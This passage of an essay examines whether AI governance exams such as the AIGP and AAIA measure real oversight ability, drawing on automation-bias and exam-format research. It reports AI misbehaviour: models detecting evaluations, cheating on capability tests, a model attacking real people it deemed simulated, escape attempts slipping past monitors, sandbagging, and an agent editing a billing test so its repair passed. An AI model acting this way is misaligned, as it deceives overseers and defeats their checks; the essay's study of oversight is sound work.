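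Experience clearly helped when the system was wrong, but beginners and veterans performed almost identically when it was right. A criterion for oversight therefore has to include enough wrong recommendations. An employer that judged its radiologists on a normal week with a good system would learn very little about how well they oversee it. Even the most experienced group misclassified more than half of the images when the system misled them, so experience alone is not a sufficient safeguard.

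Evidence on training is mixed, and the kind of training seems to matter. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues had people monitor a simulated flight task with an automated aid, alone or in crews of two. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and adding a second person reduced neither. (The AI Act's rule for biometric identification differs in requiring two people to confirm a match separately.) In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner and colleagues had 24 participants supervise a simulated industrial process with an automated aid. Those who experienced rare failures of the aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, although the training did not remove the problem completely.

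A more recent trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025), included 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice for three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the others. The trial shows that doctors who had learned to question a model's output could still be misled by it. It can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse, because every participant had taken the course.

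All of these studies measure whether a person catches errors. Oversight can also be measured by whether the work comes out better with the person than without her. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with a standardised difference of −0.23. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Across the experiments, the combination generally did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

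The people judging hotel reviews must have overruled the AI too often when it was right. In signal-detection terms, those interventions were false alarms, whatever real errors the people also caught. An overseer's value therefore depends on the system she oversees, and the same person could improve a mediocre system's decisions but make an excellent system's decisions worse. The experiments in the analysis appeared between 2020 and mid-2023. AI systems have since become much more capable, so there are probably more tasks today where frequent intervention makes decisions worse on average.

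Average accuracy is an incomplete measure of good oversight. A company may accept slightly worse decisions overall if the overseer prevents the one decision in ten thousand that would ruin a customer. Experiments that count every mistake equally can't detect that benefit, and few experiments are large enough to include many events that rare.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects it may be in a test can behave differently than it would in use, which also complicates the criterion.

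Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. In one of AISI's tests before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model may consider this without changing its behaviour, just as a shop assistant who wonders whether a customer is a mystery shopper may serve her like anyone else.

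Anthropic's investigators tried to measure something closer to an effect. They used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for test awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the awareness was connected to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The article objects that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection seems right, because without the direction and size of the effect, an overseer cannot tell from the 43% how much less to trust the audit.

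She can't always settle the question by reading what the model writes, either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Mythos 5, described the model's awareness of evaluation as significant and not always put into words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

For the criterion problem, this means the answer key may be wrong. Suppose an overseer studies a sound evaluation, finds no fault and approves the release, and six months later the model misbehaves. If the model behaved differently during testing, she may still have judged the evidence as well as anyone could. Now suppose another overseer approves a badly designed evaluation and nothing goes wrong. The second overseer looks better if only outcomes are counted. A fair measure of this part of the job would have to score the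 reasons for a decision as well as its outcome, much as the sandbagging game required evidence for each accusation.

The answer key can be wrong about what a model is able to do, as well as about how it behaved. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model that exploits a weakness in the test may appear to have solved a difficult problem. If the organisers of an experiment miss this and mark the result as genuine, they will count an overseer's correct report of cheating as a false alarm.

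Overseers can also disagree about what counts as bad behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its assigned test. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. One overseer might dismiss such an attack as play-acting, while another might report it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence of misalignment even when the model appears to believe that the situation is simulated. Under that rule the second overseer's report would count as a hit, but the organisers of an experiment would have to adopt the rule before marking began.

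Realistic simulations can help reduce the problem of test awareness. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built simulated work at an AI company that the four models they tested could not reliably distinguish from real use. Test awareness also does not affect every oversight task equally. When an overseer reads the stored log of a billing repair, or an auditor reads a bank's records, the agent has already finished its work, so it can't behave differently in response to the test. A researcher can plant a fault in the log or records and be confident of the correct answer. Test awareness is the greatest problem for people who must judge how a live model will behave after its release.

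### The person, the tools and the access

A person's measured hit rate depends partly on the tools they used and the records they reviewed. Employers want to know what the person contributes, since that is the part a certificate could cover.

The sandbagging game gives some idea of how much tools matter. The same people examined the same models twice. The second time, they were allowed to train the models, and they found one they had missed. Part of the improvement could have come from the extra 80 hours, or from what they had learned in the first 160, but Taylor and colleagues credit the new method with the discovery.

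*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes a model that OpenAI trained to criticise computer code. The model caught more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code. Contractors who worked with the model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, but reported fewer bugs that did not exist. The model thus found most of the bugs, and the contractors helped mainly by removing false alarms. A certificate showing that they could find bugs unaided would have covered the less useful part of their work.

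An overseer often sees only what an automated monitor passes on to her, and AISI describes it as typical to have one AI agent monitor another. If the monitor raises the alarm in 60% of bad cases and the human reviewer recognises 90% of those, together they catch 54%. Even a perfect reviewer would raise that only to 60%. In the least protected of AISI's simulated environments, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts to get out of its restrictions succeeded without an alarm, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. A reviewer who waited for alarms would not have learned of those escapes. The monitor saw only the model's actions, the version tested had its safeguards switched off, and the figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try.

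Outside auditors are similarly limited by how much access they have. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, argues that external evaluators need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings, because a model that recognises tests could otherwise appear benign. Apollo has an interest in getting more access, but the failure of the team without training data in the Marks game also suggests that access matters.

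An experiment would have to vary both the overseers and their tools to separate the effects of each. Several people would examine the same cases with the same tools, and each would also use other sets of tools. If scores varied mostly between people, selecting overseers carefully would make sense, but an employer would do better to spend its money on logs and monitors if the tools made more of the difference. The auditing games had too few teams to make this comparison, though the mammography experiment, in which everyone saw the same suggestions, did find a real difference between people.

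None of the experiments described here compared certified overseers with uncertified ones. The radiologists differed in experience and the flight crews in training, and neither comparison shows whether people who passed an exam in AI governance oversee AI systems better than people who did not.

It would be feasible to test whether certified overseers catch more planted faults than uncertified ones. Suppose certified overseers catch 60% and uncertified ones 50%. A study would need about 385 attempts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If each person reviewed 20 faulty logs, that would mean about 20 people per group, but probably several times as many would be needed because people within a group differ. Everyone would need the same tools and time, and the logs would have to include plenty of sound work so that the study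 also measured false alarms. The researchers would also have to match the groups on experience, since AAIA holders are already qualified auditors or accountants.

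## Whether the exams cover the job

Until someone runs a study like that, employers have to judge what a pass shows by looking at the exams' content. The third premise is that this content covers the job. IAPP and ISACA publish enough about the AIGP and the AAIA to compare the topics with the work of judging evaluations, spotting misaligned behaviour and auditing deployed systems.

### From a job to a list of questions

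An exam programme normally starts with a job analysis, a systematic study of what people in a job do and need to know. ISC2 (2024), which certifies cybersecurity staff, typically runs one for each exam every three years, or at a different interval if the work changes. Its certified members take part in workshops and surveys about the knowledge, skills and abilities that current jobs require. Certifying bodies can also interview people, hold focus groups or watch people work, according to *How to develop schemes for the certification of persons* (2016), guidance from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

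The developer then turns the findings into a blueprint. TPCB, a certification board, asks practitioners to rate tasks by importance, criticality and frequency, and uses the ratings to set the percentage of questions on each topic. How a developer combines such ratings can change an exam a great deal. Suppose people who work in AI governance rate four tasks from 1 to 5, and the exam has 85 scored questions:

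| Task | Importance | Frequency | Questions if the ratings are multiplied | Questions by importance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing policies | 4 | 5 | 32 | 21 |
| Keeping up with legal duties | 4 | 4 | 26 | 21 |
| Reviewing suppliers | 3 | 4 | 19 | 16 |
| Checking a system's log for faults | 5 | 1 | 8 | 27 |

The same survey can produce either 8 or 27 questions about logs, and neither number is wrong. But a developer who weights frequency heavily will include few questions about rare tasks, even though an overseer matters most in rare situations.

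A job analysis also describes the job as people do it now. If most of the people surveyed came from privacy work and spend their days on policies, the resulting exam will be about policies. It would cover their job accurately even if their employers would be safer with someone reading logs.

Practitioners usually write the questions. ISACA's *CISA Item Development Guide* (2018), which covers its older audit exam, tells writers to link each question to a topic and a task from the job analysis. ISACA staff then check the wording, and a panel of experienced auditors reviews the content. ISACA's *How do I write an exam question?* describes similar steps and says writers must hold the certification they write for.

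Under the 2018 guide, question writers should avoid options such as "take no action" because these resemble "none of the above". The rule is sensible, but in real oversight taking no action is often correct, and an overseer who can't leave a sound system alone will raise false alarms. If ISACA applies the same rule to the AAIA, candidates will rarely be able to answer that nothing is wrong.

### What accreditation requires

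A certifying body can ask an outside accreditor to check its procedures against ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people. In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) does these checks. ISO (2026) published the third edition of the standard in March, replacing the 2012 edition.

In the draft of that edition, ISO (2025) defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results". A certifying body has to show that it has done a job analysis, kept it up to date and used it to identify the job's tasks and the competence each one requires. It also has to match its assessment methods to that competence. ISO's 2016 guide, which explains the same requirements in the previous edition, says that a body might use a practical exam to test keyboarding speed, for example.

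These requirements rule out a hastily written exam, but they don't guarantee that the people who pass will do the job well. The draft defines validity as evidence that an assessment measures what the certification scheme intends it to measure, so a scheme that describes a job narrowly could satisfy the definition with a narrow exam. The draft also lets a scheme skip monitoring how certified people perform between renewals.

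Accreditation would at least mean that an outsider had looked at the job analysis. The AIGP doesn't appear to be accredited. IAPP's *ANAB Accreditation* lists four accredited credentials, all in privacy, and omits the AIGP. The AAIA's status is slightly less clear. ISACA's 2025 candidate guide names four accredited certifications, including the CISA but not the AAIA. However, O*NET OnLine's *Certification*, an entry in an American database of occupations, describes the AAIA as accredited by ANSI, ANAB's parent organisation. ISACA's list deserves more weight because ISACA would want to advertise an accreditation, although the AAIA could have gained one since the guide came out.

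An unaccredited exam isn't necessarily a poor one. IAPP has explained that it lacks the test data to apply for accreditation for two of its smaller privacy credentials. But the AIGP can't be unaccredited simply because its subject is new, since other bodies have quickly gained accreditation for new AI credentials. CompTIA announced accreditation for SecAI+, an exam in AI and cybersecurity, the same year it introduced the exam. TRECCERT has accredited certifications for people who implement or audit AI management systems under another standard, ISO/IEC 42001.

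IAPP and ISACA publish the lists of topics for their AI exams, but not the studies behind them. For the AIGP, IAPP credits the advisory board that helped draw up the list. For a related exam on AI risk, ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIR exam?* says the topics and tasks result from extensive research and validation by experts around the world. Neither statement gives the number of people who took part or the jobs they held. Accreditation might not have made this information public, because the draft standard does not include the job analysis in its list of what a certification body must publish.

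The missing detail matters because clinicians, compliance officers and safety evaluators oversee AI in different ways. An exam based on a survey of compliance officers could cover their work well but the evaluators' work badly. Without the study, an employer can't tell whose job the exam covers.

### How late a profession can define its job

A profession can examine people for a long time without settling what they need to be able to do. *Building a Better Bar* reports that the American bar exam had existed for more than a century without an agreed, evidence-based definition of minimum competence. Without one, it argues, nobody can know whether the exam measures the competence lawyers need or is an artificial barrier to the profession.

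To define minimum competence, the researchers held 50 focus groups, 41 with new lawyers and nine with their supervisors, about the knowledge and skills that new lawyers need. They identified 12 interlocking components. They concluded that multiple-choice questions bear little resemblance to the thinking lawyers do, and recommended written performance tests, open-book exams and more time for test-takers.

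People in focus groups can describe the skills they believe they need and still be wrong about which ones prevent mistakes. Checking would require observing lawyers at work. Even so, the study started with the work lawyers do, then moved to what kind of exam would suit it.

AI governance has taken these steps far faster than law did, but in a less helpful order. IAPP published its framework of roles and skills more than two years after its exam. It may now revise the exam to fit the framework, but people who passed before then took an exam that IAPP wrote without the framework.

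### What the AIGP covers

The AIGP's list of topics, which IAPP calls the Body of Knowledge, has four domains. Each domain contains several competencies, and IAPP breaks these down into performance indicators, which are short descriptions of what a candidate should know or be able to do. In the 2025 version, IAPP assigned 16 to 20 questions to the foundations of AI governance and 19 to 23 to laws, standards and frameworks. It assigned 21 to 25 each to governing AI development and governing AI deployment and use. Version 2.1 keeps these four domains.

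Misalignment appears in version 2.1 as one example within a competency worth 4 to 6 questions. Even if all of those questions were about misalignment, they would make up at most about 7% of the 85 scored questions. Because it is only one example, a candidate could easily get no questions about it. An employer therefore learns almost nothing from a pass about whether the candidate would notice an AI agent changing a test file.

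Audits and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, get more coverage. They appear in one indicator in each of two competencies, which together account for 17 to 21 questions, or about 20% to 25% of the score. Their own share must be smaller, because those competencies also contain other indicators. IAPP sets a range for each competency but not for each indicator, so the exact share is unknown.

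The outline also covers judging evaluations. IAPP's study guide lists the use of data in training and testing as a competency for AI development, and activities to assess the system as one for deployment. An exam question on either could be about whether 50 successful trials justify a release, or just as easily about which document should record the trials.

The exam questions may be less demanding than the verbs in the Body of Knowledge suggest. It expects candidates to be able to "conduct" some activities and "evaluate" others, but IAPP says that its questions are mostly at two levels, remember/understand and apply/analyze. These terms come from a common ranking of learning objectives, in which "evaluate" is a higher level. So the exam may test an indicator about conducting red teaming with a question about the purpose of red teaming.

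The case studies may come closer to the job, since candidates must apply what they know to a situation. A candidate could read a description of a lender's review process and have to identify what is missing, which is part of what an auditor does. But whoever wrote the case would already have chosen which facts to include.

### What the AAIA covers

ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* lists three domains: AI governance and risk (33% of the exam), AI operations (46%), and AI auditing tools and techniques (21%). Auditing is the smallest domain, with about 19 of the 90 questions, which makes some sense because every candidate already holds an audit or accounting credential.

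ISACA also lists 23 tasks, and 21 of them begin with "Evaluate". An auditor's job is to evaluate, so the verb fits better than "understand" would. But the things the auditor must evaluate are often only indirectly related to the AI system. Nine of the tasks are about a company's programmes, such as its privacy programme or its management of suppliers. A company can have a good programme for handling incidents even if its AI agent causes incidents that nobody notices.

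The outline is most useful for the auditor at the bank. One task is to evaluate "the design and effectiveness of controls specific to AI". This covers the failure in the review of loans every four seconds, a control that is well designed but doesn't work. The outline also covers collecting evidence and analysing data, which is how the auditor would discover the problem. Someone who already knew how to audit and had mastered this material would have a good idea of where to look.

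It offers less to the person judging an evaluation. The list includes testing techniques and sampling methods, either of which could cover the limits of a small test. According to research cited in ISACA's *Why IT Auditors Need AAIA*, auditors of AI need to know about statistics and mathematics as well as the underlying models. Yet none of the 12 questions in ISACA's *Free AAIA Practice Quiz* requires a calculation. ISACA does not let candidates bring a calculator or paper, though a question could still require simple mental arithmetic, such as dividing 3 by 50.

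The outline doesn't mention misaligned behaviour. The nearest topic is supervision of AI solutions, including their outputs and decisions. Another task is to evaluate models to ensure that AI solutions are "aligned to business objectives, policies, and procedures", but "aligned" here could mean only that a system does what the company bought it for. The agent that altered the billing test had an acceptable business objective, and its fault was changing the test to look as if it had met that objective.

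### What a right answer shows

The official sample questions give some idea of how the exams treat these topics, though they are only a small sample. ISACA says its practice questions are as difficult as those on the exam.

One IAPP question has candidates pick which three of five things a company should track when it monitors a model in use. The right answers are data drift, data quality, and latency and computational metrics. The wrong ones are historical training data and internal training processes. A candidate who answers correctly probably understands that the data a model receives can change after release, while its past training can't. Anyone monitoring a model needs to know this.

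A correct answer to IAPP's question does not show that a candidate would recognise drift, because the question names drift and the candidate only has to decide whether it belongs on a list. Suppose a hospital's model was trained on data from patients with an average age of 50, and the average among new patients has risen to 68 over six months. The overseer would have to ask for the ages, notice the change and decide whether the model still works for older patients.

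ISACA asks what an organisation should do when a risk from AI exceeds acceptable levels but can't be avoided. The options are to modify the system, stop using AI, hand its management to a third party, or actively monitor the risk. ISACA's answer is to monitor it. A candidate who chooses this answer shows that she knows a standard approach to a risk that a company has decided to tolerate.

Overseers often have to judge whether a risk really is unavoidable, but the question gives that as a fact. It also leaves out what could go wrong. ISACA accepts in its explanation that stopping might be justified if the threat were severe enough, so the best answer for a tool that drafts meeting notes could be a terrible one for a tool that doses patients. The 2018 guide for CISA question writers warns against questions with too little context to settle on one answer, and this one seems to have that fault.

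In another question, ISACA asks for the most effective way to manage an uneven class distribution. This is when a model has far more examples of one category than another, such as 9,900 honest transactions and 100 fraudulent ones. ISACA's answer is to evaluate the spread of the data during preparation. It rejects "gathering more data to address data imbalance" because the extra data might not come from the smaller category.

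A data scientist could fairly object that evaluating the spread reveals that only 1% of the transactions are fraudulent but doesn't change that share. Adding more examples of fraud would change it, and someone who collects data "to address data imbalance" would presumably look for those. A right answer here shows some knowledge of the problem mixed with skill at guessing what the question's writer had in mind. Testing theorists call that skill construct-irrelevant, meaning that it isn't part of what the exam is supposed to measure.

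Some of the questions mainly test definitions. IAPP asks what makes a system explainable, and the answer is that people can understand it. ISACA asks how generative adversarial networks, a type of model that creates realistic data, improve their results. The CISA guide bars questions that directly test the meaning of terms, because an inexperienced candidate can answer them after studying a manual. That rule is for another exam, but the reason for it applies even more strongly to the AIGP, which requires no experience.

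### A complaint from someone who failed

Donna Gallaher thinks the AIGP exam covers the job but tests it wrongly, mainly because it rewards "utopian" answers over practical business decisions. In *Why I Failed the AIGP Exam*, she writes that she failed twice despite more than 20 years in cybersecurity and two earlier IAPP certifications.

In one example from Gallaher's exam preparation, an AI system shows bias against a demographic group during testing, but within the limits the project had set. The answer she learned was to form a committee of stakeholders and reassess the model before going ahead. She says a real organisation would release the system and investigate the bias at the same time, provided it had limited the harm to individuals. She thinks endless committees delay useful systems and push staff towards unapproved AI tools.

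Gallaher wants the exam to teach Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method that expresses risks as probabilities and sums of money. She has an interest in this remedy because she co-chairs the Atlanta chapter of the FAIR Institute, which promotes the method and published her article. She also failed the exam, which gives her another reason to criticize it.

She objects that IAPP doesn't tell candidates which answers they got wrong, but that also means she can't know that she failed because of her practical answers about risk. She might have lost the points on European law or on how models work.

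Delay does harm, just as a false alarm does, and if an exam always treated the most cautious option as correct, people would learn to object too often. In the example, whether the committee is worth the delay depends on how many people the bias would affect, how badly, and how easily the company could reverse the decisions, so numbers would help in making that choice.

FAIR might not supply the right numbers, though. A company's expected loss can be small while the harm to the people it turns down is large, particularly if they never learn why. The project's limits may also be flawed. If the team that wanted to release the system set those limits without considering the people turned down, meeting them proves little, and an overseer should question them. That makes the cautious answer in Gallaher's example quite defensible.

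ISACA's question about unavoidable risk leans the other way, towards continuing and monitoring closely. The two situations differ, and one question from each source is far too little to show its general approach. But an employer should be careful about treating a pass on either exam as evidence of sound judgement about when to stop a system, because that judgement depends heavily on facts that a short question leaves out.

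### How much a foundation exam has to cover

IAPP has a good reply to much of this, which is that a foundation exam doesn't need to cover everything certificate holders will do, and no three-hour exam could. A person who governs AI in a company may never read an agent's log herself, but she needs to know that somebody should read it, to arrange for that, and to understand the report. For her, 19 to 23 questions on laws and standards could be a reasonable share of the exam, and questions about the purpose of an audit may be more suitable than questions about how to carry one out.

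The reply works as long as IAPP claims only that the credential shows the "fundamental understanding" described in its study guide, which fits the published outline well. But in the same guide, IAPP also makes the stronger claim that the credential proves ability, including in "identification and mitigation of bias".

An exam would have to make candidates identify bias to support the claim about bias. It could give them a table of loan decisions in which approval rates look equal across groups overall but differ sharply between groups among applicants with the same income. IAPP may have such questions in its case studies, but nothing in its published samples or stated levels suggests that it does. The draft of ISO/IEC 17024 would require a certifying body's marketing to be accurate and not misleading, so an accreditor could reasonably ask about the difference between the two descriptions.

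The case for the AAIA is stronger for one of the three jobs, auditing AI systems. Its outline covers much of what an auditor should know, and its entry rules mean that holders have learned elsewhere how to audit. Both exams list topics relevant to judging evaluations but don't show how deeply their questions cover them. The published content of either exam gives an employer very little evidence that a holder can spot misaligned behaviour.

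## What a multiple-choice question can draw out

The exams test even well-chosen topics through multiple-choice questions. The fourth premise is that choosing among the given answers takes the same skill as finding a fault that nobody has pointed out. If so, IAPP and ISACA could fix most of the gaps in their exams by adding topics. If not, people who would never notice misaligned behaviour could still pass an exam with twenty questions about it.

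### Miller's four levels

In *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance* (1990), the physician George Miller gave medical schools a way to describe this problem by dividing clinical competence into four levels: knows, knows how, shows how and does. *Section 12 approval*, an article about training courses for doctors, illustrates them with a blood test. A clinician *knows* if she can say what a blood test is and when a patient needs one, and *knows how* if she can describe how to take blood. She *shows how* when she takes blood from a manikin, and *does* it when she takes blood from a patient.

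Similar levels apply to the case of the AI agent that altered a billing test. At the "knows" level, an overseer knows that a passing test is evidence only if the agent didn't change the test. At the "knows how" level, she can explain how she would check a repair. At the "shows how" level, she finds the edit in a log that an examiner gives her. At the top level, she finds it in the fortieth log of an ordinary week, while a colleague waits for her approval.

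Norcini (2003), in *Work based assessment*, stresses that the top level of Miller's pyramid concerns what happens in practice, whereas the other levels can all be observed in an artificial test. According to Witheridge, Ferns and Scott-Smith (2019) in *Revisiting Miller's pyramid in medical education*, Miller complained that medical schools tested knowledge too much and conduct with patients too little. Their paper places ordinary multiple-choice questions at the bottom level, and essays and longer multiple-choice formats at the second. Miller himself emphasised simulation for the third, as Ten Cate, Carraccio and colleagues (2021) note in *Entrustment Decision Making*. *A Competency Framework for Medical AI Education* has since used the levels to describe what doctors should be able to do with AI systems.

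IAPP says most AIGP questions ask candidates to remember, understand, apply or analyse, which would put the exam on Miller's two lower levels. The exam could still indicate competence, because the levels classify what an examiner observes, and people who can describe a procedure well may also tend to carry it out well. Evidence is needed to establish whether they do.

Giving candidates a list of options could weaken a test in both of the ways that testing specialists worry about. The test could miss part of the ability it is meant to measure, because candidates never have to come up with an answer. It could also reward a different skill, such as spotting which option the examiner wanted.

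### The case for the format

Hift (2014), in *Should essays and other "open-ended"-type questions retain a place*, argues, partly for practical reasons, that final medical exams could drop written answers altogether. A candidate can answer dozens of multiple-choice questions in the time a few essays take, so her result depends less on whether the examiner picked a topic she had studied. Hift cites research on university entrance exams in which 75 minutes of multiple choice gave results as reliable as three hours of open questions, which cost 300 times as much to mark.

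Markers also disagree. When several markers scored the same written paper in a final medical exam, their scores differed significantly on half of the questions. A certifying body that tests thousands of people worldwide has good reason to avoid an exam where passing depends on who marks the answers.

More importantly, the two formats seem to measure much the same thing. Hift reports that a 2003 meta-analysis by Rodriguez found a correlation of 0.92 between scores with and without answer options across 21 studies that used the same questions in both formats, and 0.85 across 35 studies that used different questions. A correlation of 1 would mean that one score predicted the other perfectly.

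A later and larger analysis, Breuer, Scherndl and Ortner's *Effects of response format on achievement and aptitude assessment results* (2023), combined 102 studies and found a lower average correlation of 0.67. It also gives Rodriguez's uncorrected figure as 0.67, so the higher numbers presumably include a correction for measurement error. Such a correction is reasonable. If two tests of exactly the same knowledge each have a reliability of 0.75, measurement error alone will hold their correlation down to about 0.75. An observed 0.67 would then correspond to a true correlation of about 0.89 (0.67 ÷ 0.75).

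The subject also affects how closely scores on the two formats agree. Hift describes a study of American school exams by Lissitz and colleagues, in which the correlation was 0.94 in algebra and biology, 0.83 in US government and 0.74 in English. AI governance, with its laws and policies, is probably closer to government than to algebra. *Stop Worrying about Multiple-Choice* concludes that the response format doesn't change what a test measures when it tests plain facts, such as the capital of Sweden.

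Multiple-choice questions can also test much more than factual recall. One of Hift's examples describes a 24-year-old woman with a nosebleed, weight loss, swollen lymph nodes, small purple spots on her skin and a very low platelet count. The candidate has to choose the most urgent of five treatments, all of which are used for patients with similar symptoms. The candidate must first work out that the woman probably has HIV and that an immune disorder probably explains her low platelet count. Hift concludes that the information a question presents matters more than the format of the answer.

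That strongly supports the case studies in the AIGP exam, which could work the same way. But somebody has already noticed this patient's spots and ordered the blood count before the candidate reads the case, so the question doesn't test whether the candidate would have done either.

### What the options give away

Critics of multiple-choice questions point out that work doesn't come with a list of answers. Sam, Hameed and colleagues (2016), in *Validity of very short answer versus single best answer questions*, make this point about doctors and propose questions that candidates answer in a few words of their own. *Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple choice questions* adds that listing options encourages students to study to recognize the right answer, since that may be enough to pass.

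Mee, Pandian and colleagues (2023), in *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions on a high-stakes test*, measured how much the options help American medical students. They took 100 multiple-choice questions written for the national licensing exam and made a second version of each without the options. They then placed both versions at random in an exam that counted towards students' grades, and no student saw both versions of a question. On the 71 questions that the researchers could mark in both versions, students were right 80% of the time with options and 65% without.

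Blind guessing explains very little of that difference. Students guessing blindly should choose each option about equally often, yet on average only 1% chose the least popular wrong answer. Most of those who gained from the list must have recognised the answer or ruled out some of the others. *Comparing single-best-answer and very-short-answer questions*, a British study by Mee and colleagues, also reports that options helped 1,417 volunteers at 20 medical schools by much more than the 20% that guessing among five would produce.

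The most recent meta-analysis adds only limited evidence. In *Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education*, Sher, Arshad and colleagues (2026) could compare scores from only three studies, and at first they found no clear difference between the formats. Scores were lower without options only after they excluded one study, in which the investigators had marked the short answers by hand.

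Even a little knowledge can earn more points when a question lists possible answers. Suppose a candidate knows the answers to 51 of the AIGP's 85 scored questions, which is 60%. Guessing blindly among four options on the other 34 would raise her score to about 70% on average. If she can rule out two options each time, she would average 80%. The extra points reflect some mix of partial knowledge and practice with exams.

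None of this proves that multiple choice passes the wrong people. If options raised everyone's score by 15 points, the ranking would stay the same and the certifying body could set a higher pass mark. Mee and colleagues lean towards this view because both versions of their questions distinguished stronger from weaker students about equally well. But they judged who was stronger by the rest of the same exam, which was all multiple choice. Their result shows that the two formats largely agree, but it can't show whether either reflects how a doctor works.

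Two details of the experiment matter more for oversight than the averages. The first is that a panel of physicians judged the other 29 questions unfair without answer options, because questions such as "What is the best next step in diagnosis?" then had too many defensible answers. The panel was right to drop such questions from an exam. But an overseer who finds an odd result also has many defensible next steps, and an exam built only from questions with one clear answer will rarely test how she chooses among them.

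The second detail is that one question became very difficult without the printed options. The correct answer was that the patient needed no further tests, but students apparently assumed that the examiner wanted them to do something. With the options printed, they could see that doing nothing was a possible answer. Overseers need to consider that possibility without being prompted.

The correlations can also show only so much about premise 4. When researchers compare the same question with and without options, both groups of candidates are given the question, so they know there is a diagnosis to make or a treatment to choose. The overseer in premise 4 is given only a report that all is well. A correlation of 0.92 is good evidence that a person who picks the right answer could often have written it, but little evidence that she would have thought to ask the question herself.

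### The billing log as an exam question

The altered billing test makes a perfectly respectable exam question:

*An AI agent reports that it has repaired a billing program and that all tests pass. Its log shows that two repairs failed the same test, after which the agent changed the expected amount in that test to match the program's output. What should the overseer do first?*

- *A. Approve the repair, because the full set of tests now passes.*
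- *B. Find out whether the old expected amount was out of date, and reject the repair if it was not.*
- *C. Have the agent write further tests, and approve the repair if it passes them.*
- *D. Stop using the agent for billing and report it to its developer.*

The answer is B. A candidate who chooses it probably understands why the altered test proves little, and why she should still check before rejecting the repair. Someone who thinks more tests are always better would wrongly choose C. An employer would want an overseer to know these things.

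At work, though, she would have had to do a good deal more. The question has relieved her of the following:

- deciding to open the log, although the agent's report gave no cause for concern
- finding one changed line among several hundred
- reading the code well enough to see what the change did
- connecting the change with the two failed repairs
- thinking of an innocent explanation, which option B supplies
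- working out the correct amount from the company's prices
- asking whether the agent had done the same thing in earlier work
- telling a colleague who wants the repair today that it isn't ready.

The question's writer has already done the first four and, by listing the options, the fifth. The rest never come up. The question therefore tests only the principle, which is the easiest part to learn from a study guide.

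A better-written question could leave more of the work to the candidate. It could follow Hift's advice about the information presented by printing forty lines of the log and asking which of four entries is the best reason to withhold approval. The candidate would then have to read code, but she would still have only four entries to compare, and she could infer from the word "withhold" that something was wrong. Livingston (2009), a testing specialist at the exam developer ETS, similarly writes that a multiple-choice history test can show whether students can tell correct from incorrect statements about how facts are related, but not whether they can write a well-reasoned essay.

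### Finding five mistakes

American bar examiners have developed a format that lies between choosing an answer and doing the job. Carolyn Williams, a law professor, describes it in AccessLex's bar exam newsletter, *Raising the Bar* (2026). One sample task for the new NextGen bar exam gives candidates an email from a supervisor, part of a transcript, a procedural rule and part of a draft complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. Candidates have to find five mistakes in the draft and, for each one, name the paragraph, describe the mistake and explain how they would correct it. The mistakes can be legal or factual, or can break the procedural rule provided.

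Only one of the exam's six legal-writing tasks clearly requires candidates to write a document from scratch. In three others, candidates read somebody else's draft and explain what should change and why. Williams argues that judging a draft is a separate skill from rewriting it, because a person can improve a sentence without saying what was wrong with it. An overseer needs the first skill, because she has to convince other people that a release should wait, and saying she would have done it differently won't convince them.

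This task tests much of what the billing question left out, because candidates have to find the faulty paragraphs themselves. They do this by comparing the draft with the transcript, much as an auditor compares a bank's description of its reviews with the log. But candidates are told that the draft contains five mistakes, so they know it is faulty and know when they have found everything. They may read quite differently when nobody has told them to expect mistakes.

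This would be easy to fix in an oversight exam. Examiners could give candidates several short logs, some faulty and some sound, and ask them to write down any entry that should hold up approval, and why. Candidates would lose marks for objecting to sound work, so the test would measure false alarms as well as faults caught. It would still fall short of having people do the job itself, since candidates would know they were looking for faults.

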